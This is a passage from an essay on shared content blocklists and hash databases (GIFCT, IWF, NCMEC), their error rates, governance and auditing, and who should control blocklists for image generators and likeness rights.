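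GIFCT has since become an independent non-profit, with an advisory committee that includes people from governments and civil society. A human rights assessment recommended extending the board beyond the four founding companies, and members elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026, according to GIFCT's *2025* (2025), a review of the year. Researchers from START, an academic consortium that studies terrorism, led GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, which recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT planned to carry out the recommendations during 2025.

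When GIFCT announced its latest annual report, published in May 2026, it said that it had activated its emergency procedure for attacks 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024. The emergency procedure and the growing membership make the accuracy of the database matter more.

These changes spread power among more companies, but the advisory committee can only make recommendations. Users still seem to have no procedure for challenging an entry directly. Someone whose documentary disappears from several platforms has to appeal to each one, and may never learn that a single shared entry caused the removals.

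### Whether sharing a list makes mistakes worse

Douek mainly warns that a shared list can spread one company's mistake to every other member. GIFCT would presumably answer that each member decides for itself how to handle a match. Douek doubts that this helps smaller companies much, because they lack the staff to check every match and may have to accept the large platforms' judgement.

Suppose 20 platforms each check the same 100,000 harmless pictures, and any list they use wrongly includes one in 1,000 of them. If the platforms keep separate lists and make independent mistakes, each wrongly blocks 100 pictures, for a total of 2,000 blocks. These fall on about 1,980 different pictures, nearly all of which are still available on the other 19 platforms. If the platforms share one list, the 2,000 blocks fall on the same 100 pictures, which are blocked on all 20 platforms.

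The shared list is worse for those 100 pictures but much easier to correct, because its keeper has to remove 100 entries instead of about 2,000. A platform that has deleted a picture must also restore it, which is why Douek wants a successful challenge on one platform to count for the whole network. If this happened automatically, one user's successful appeal could help everyone else who had posted the same picture. GIFCT would have to guard against members that grant appeals carelessly, perhaps by asking a second company to confirm each correction.

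Defenders of shared lists point out that small companies could not produce good lists by themselves. YouTube has spent more than $100 million on Content ID. Mariusz Żurawek was running JustPaste.it, a site for sharing text and pictures, by himself when supporters of Islamic State began using it for propaganda. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic and could have blocked the language altogether, but joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. IWF's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025) describes a similar service, Image Intercept, which lets smaller companies use the charity's list of child abuse images.

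Sharing also spares victims from reporting the same picture repeatedly. A woman whose former partner has posted an intimate picture of her on ten sites would otherwise have to report it to ten companies, and to another if it appeared on an eleventh. With StopNCII, she can submit the picture's hash once.

Douek accepts much of this, and would allow shared lists where the material is illegal, fairly easy to define, and hard to detect without expensive tools. Child abuse images meet all three conditions. For lawful but controversial speech, Douek thinks each platform should make its own rules and defend them in public. This seems right for generators too, since a shared list of politicians might leave a cartoonist with no generator to use, while a shared list of abuse images doesn't reduce users' lawful choices.

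### The IWF and the Wikipedia page

In December 2008, the IWF added a Wikipedia page to its list of web addresses for British internet providers to block. The page was about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions, whose cover showed a naked girl.

The block on the picture also left most people in Britain unable to edit any page on Wikipedia. Several large internet providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few computers to filter it, so Wikipedia could no longer tell those customers apart. If it blocked one vandal, it blocked everyone who seemed to share the vandal's address.

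The IWF reversed its decision within days. Douek describes the entry as a mistake, but the IWF still considered the picture potentially illegal. It removed the page from the list because the picture was old and widely available. The analysts were good at judging images, but they also needed to consider what blocking an encyclopedia page would do. People noticed the block immediately because Wikipedia was famous, but the owner of a small website might have waited much longer for a reversal.

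Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor for England and Wales, audited the IWF's respect for human rights in 2013. He found its appeals process and the independence of its inspections "insufficiently robust", and the IWF later appointed a retired judge to lead its inspections. IWF staff also review old entries. The IWF reports that 197,730 of the 514,831 image and video assessments they made in 2025 were for quality control or to add detail to existing records. The other 317,101 were of new images and videos.

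The IWF has an advantage over GIFCT because the same body decides what to list, keeps the list and hears complaints. That also makes an outside judge more necessary, since the IWF would otherwise be reviewing its own decisions.

### NCMEC between charity and state

NCMEC is a private charity, but American law gives it a public role. Companies must report the child abuse images they find to NCMEC, although they don't have to look for them.

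In 2016, a federal appeals court held that NCMEC counted as a government body under the constitutional rule against unreasonable searches. AOL's software had matched one of four pictures attached to an email, and AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC without looking at it. An NCMEC analyst then opened the email and all four pictures without a warrant, which the court treated as a government search.

This ruling makes it risky for the US government to take closer control of the list. If Congress required companies to match every upload against it, defendants could argue that the companies were searching on the government's behalf, and a court might exclude the evidence. Keeping matching voluntary helps avoid this, but it also lets a company decide not to do it.

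NCMEC is also close to the companies that use its list. Douek cites a 2019 *New York Times* investigation that found close ties to Silicon Valley and raised questions about NCMEC's governance. Such ties can help, because companies supply money, tools and reports. But an organisation that depends on companies may be slower to criticise them, so outsiders need to check how it is run and funded as well as the images on its list. Concentrix's audit found very few wrong entries, but it did not examine how NCMEC deals with its funders.

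### Public registries

Developers could at least use a public registry to look up who claims to own a work. The EU has been considering one for AI training. Its 2019 copyright directive lets rightsholders bar companies from copying their works for commercial data mining, which includes much AI training. Rightsholders currently do this in many ways, such as with a file on a website, a line in its terms of use or a tag inside a picture, so a developer can easily miss a notice.

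The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trade marks and designs, found in *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025) that no single opt-out method had become standard. It suggested that public bodies could help, for example by running opt-out databases. The office also announced a Copyright Knowledge Centre to advise creators. The European Commission has separately looked into whether a central opt-out registry would be feasible.

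Such a registry would be useful, but it would not be a blocklist. An illustrator who opts out asks developers not to train on her pictures, but a model may still produce something similar, as CommonCanvas does with Mickey Mouse. The registry would also rely on people's own declarations, so a company like MediaMuv could make false claims there too. But musicians could at least search for their own songs and see who had claimed them.

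The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give people a right to control realistic digital copies of their faces and voices. The version introduced in May would have had the Copyright Office keep an online directory of rights in dead people's likenesses. The right would last for ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed that they had recently used the likeness in public with authorisation.

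A directory with expiry dates would prevent some of the entry errors found in Content ID, but it would still have gaps. It would not include living people, and because registration would be voluntary for the first ten years, a missing name would not prove that a likeness was free to use.

The bill would also have required a platform that mainly hosts users' uploads to remove later copies of a fake video with the same fingerprint, once it had received a valid notice about the video. Under the bill's definition, a fingerprint had to make a false match practically impossible. This would protect people who upload something similar, but a tiny edit might be enough to get around it, because a platform could not easily meet that standard with the loose thresholds that catch altered copies.

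An uploader who objected would have needed to sign a counter-notice in front of a notary. The platform could then have restored the video, but only after 14 days. To discourage false notices, the bill set a penalty of at least $25,000 for each one, including those sent without considering the exceptions in good faith.

The bill would have required less of developers of general-purpose generators. It would have made a product's supplier liable mainly if the product's main purpose or advertised use was to copy particular people without permission. It did not require a developer like OpenAI to keep a list of faces.

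The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The committee replaced the original text, but the new version, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), still defines a digital fingerprint. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill on 30 September when Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

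### Regulators and courts

Governments can also put the wrong things on a list. In April 2019, a French police unit that looks for terrorist material online sent the Internet Archive, a digital library, more than 500 web addresses that it identified as terrorist propaganda. According to Douek, these included a page of classic books from Project Gutenberg, a large collection of Grateful Dead concerts, and recordings from the American public affairs channel C-SPAN.

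The library could tell from the addresses that something had gone wrong. If the unit had added hashes directly to a shared database, each platform would have seen only strings of digits. Governments may also be tempted to list their critics. Technology companies feared this when they first discussed a terrorism database in 2016. Cindy Cohn, then head of EFF, said, "I wouldn't want a central location where censorship decisions get made."

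A court is safer in this respect because both sides can present evidence and the judge has to give reasons. Only a court could settle who owned Skibidi Toilet, since Next Level had registrations that appeared valid. But a lawsuit costs far more than most refused pictures are worth, and a court cannot examine thousands of entries one by one. Courts are best suited to appeals in a few important cases. Europe's certified dispute bodies are a cheaper model for the rest, provided developers have to follow their decisions.

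A regulator can usefully set rules for whoever keeps a list without choosing the entries. For example, it could require the keeper to answer complaints by a deadline or publish an error rate.

### Checking a list that has to stay secret

Many blocklists don't need to be secret. A developer can publish the names of the cartoon characters it blocks, and anyone who finds a public-domain character such as Rumpelstiltskin among them can object. But a list of people who have asked not to appear in sexual pictures must stay secret, because publishing it would draw attention to them. Hashes of abuse and intimate images must also stay secret, because they can help attackers.

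Outsiders can still check a secret list by taking a sample. If auditors examine n entries at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about

3 / n

With a sample of 3,000 entries, the limit is one in 1,000. The moderators who audited NCMEC's list each made about 3,000 decisions per working day, so one person could review that sample in a day. Terrorist material would take longer, because an auditor has to consider whether a clip comes from propaganda or from a news report about it.

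Even if auditors found no errors in a sample of 3,000 items, about 400 of the 408,000 items in GIFCT's database could still be wrong. The sample would also probably miss an entry like the Colombian police cartoon, because any particular item has only a 0.7% chance of being included. Auditors should therefore take a second sample from the matches. An entry that causes one match in 100 would appear about 30 times in a sample of 3,000 matches, however long the list was.

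Unlike Concentrix's moderators, auditors should not know in advance which items are on the list. An organiser could mix listed pictures with similar ones that the keeper rejected and see whether the auditors sort them as the keeper did. The organiser could also submit harmless items as new entries and count how many the keeper accepts, much as researchers tested Content ID with their own uploads.

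The keeper should then publish the results, even if they are embarrassing. Douek points out that if a consortium mainly reports how many hashes it has added, its members have a reason to add more but not to add them carefully. Publishing an error rate would also give them a reason to remove bad entries. The rate needs to come with a count of the people affected, because a single bad entry can cause hundreds of removals.

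An audit covers the list on a single day, and users have to trust that the company is still using the same one. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) worked on this problem in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*. They designed three kinds of proof for systems like Apple's, in which a phone checks pictures against a list that the phone's owner cannot read.

The first proof shows that named outside groups have approved the list. A phone can verify their approval without learning any of the hashes, so the company could not secretly swap in a different list. With such a proof, Apple's customers could have checked that outside groups had approved its list instead of trusting the company.

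The second lets the company prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list without revealing the rest of the list. A newspaper could ask for this proof for a famous protest photograph. If someone has altered an illegal picture on the list so that it has the same hash as the photograph, the request may also help reveal this, because the company could not prove that the hash was absent.

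The third proof ensures that users eventually find out about false matches, so they can complain and the public can learn how often these errors happen.

The researchers describe the methods as efficient and compatible with existing designs, but accept that technology cannot fully solve the problem of trust. A proof can show that the IWF approved a list, but not that it was right to do so. The method also works only for hashes. If a developer blocks the concept "Mario", a proof that Nintendo approved the entry doesn't show whether the filter will also block a plumber in a red cap.

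### One controller for every category

It makes sense for different organizations to control the lists for child abuse images and copyrighted characters, since NCMEC would be a poor judge of whether Mario's copyright has expired and Nintendo should not decide which pictures show child abuse. It also makes sense to separate the power to propose an entry from the power to approve it.

| Category | Who should propose entries | Who should approve them | Who should hear complaints |
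|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse images | Analysts, police and companies | Specialist charities in more than one country | An independent judge or inspector |
| Intimate images | The person shown | A reviewer, after the first match | The platform, then an independent body |
| Likenesses | The person, or heirs for a limited time | A service that verifies identity | An independent dispute body |
| Copyrighted characters | The owner | A registry that records versions, countries and expiry dates | A dispute body, then a court |
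| Artistic styles | The artist | The developer, under a published policy | The developer, with reasons in writing |
| Political figures | Nobody in advance, except for sexual images | The developer, by checking each picture | An independent dispute body |

Child abuse images are the easiest case for a shared list, because almost every country bans them. Developers can use the list's hashes to remove these images from their training data, but they need a separate check for new images.

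A platform can hide an intimate image as soon as its hash matches and have someone review it afterwards. Generators need a different rule, because a user may ask for a sexual picture of somebody who has never submitted anything. A developer can refuse to generate sexual pictures of any real person who has not shown that they consent, which does not require a list of names.

When the actor Helen Marsh asks a service to block her likeness, the service can confirm that the request is hers. The entry should include her profession and some reference photographs as well as her name, so that a filter can recognise her without blocking the botanist of the same name. She should not have the final say over caricatures, because people are seldom the best judges of jokes about themselves.

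Characters need the most detailed records. A registry would let Disney enter its version of Pooh and let a teacher point to the 1926 book, which is in the public domain in the United States. Charging owners for each entry seems a fair way to fund the registry, with lower fees for independent artists. A fee would also discourage companies from registering thousands of characters they don't own. Developers would still have to judge whether a new drawing shows the listed version, because no registry can settle that in advance.

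Artistic style is harder because copyright generally protects particular pictures, not the way an artist paints. A registry of styles would give artists a right they have so far lacked in law. A developer may still choose to respect a living illustrator's wishes, as OpenAI does, but it should present this as its own policy. It should also test whether blocking her style harms other illustrators with similar styles, and avoid erasing the style from the model's weights.

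Political figures should not control their own entries, since they could use them to block cartoons, and a government agency that reported to a president would be little safer. A developer can instead check whether a finished picture looks like a real photograph of something that never happened. Developers would sometimes get this wrong, but they would make different mistakes, so a cartoonist whose drawing one generator refuses could try another. That is a good reason for them not to share a list of political figures.
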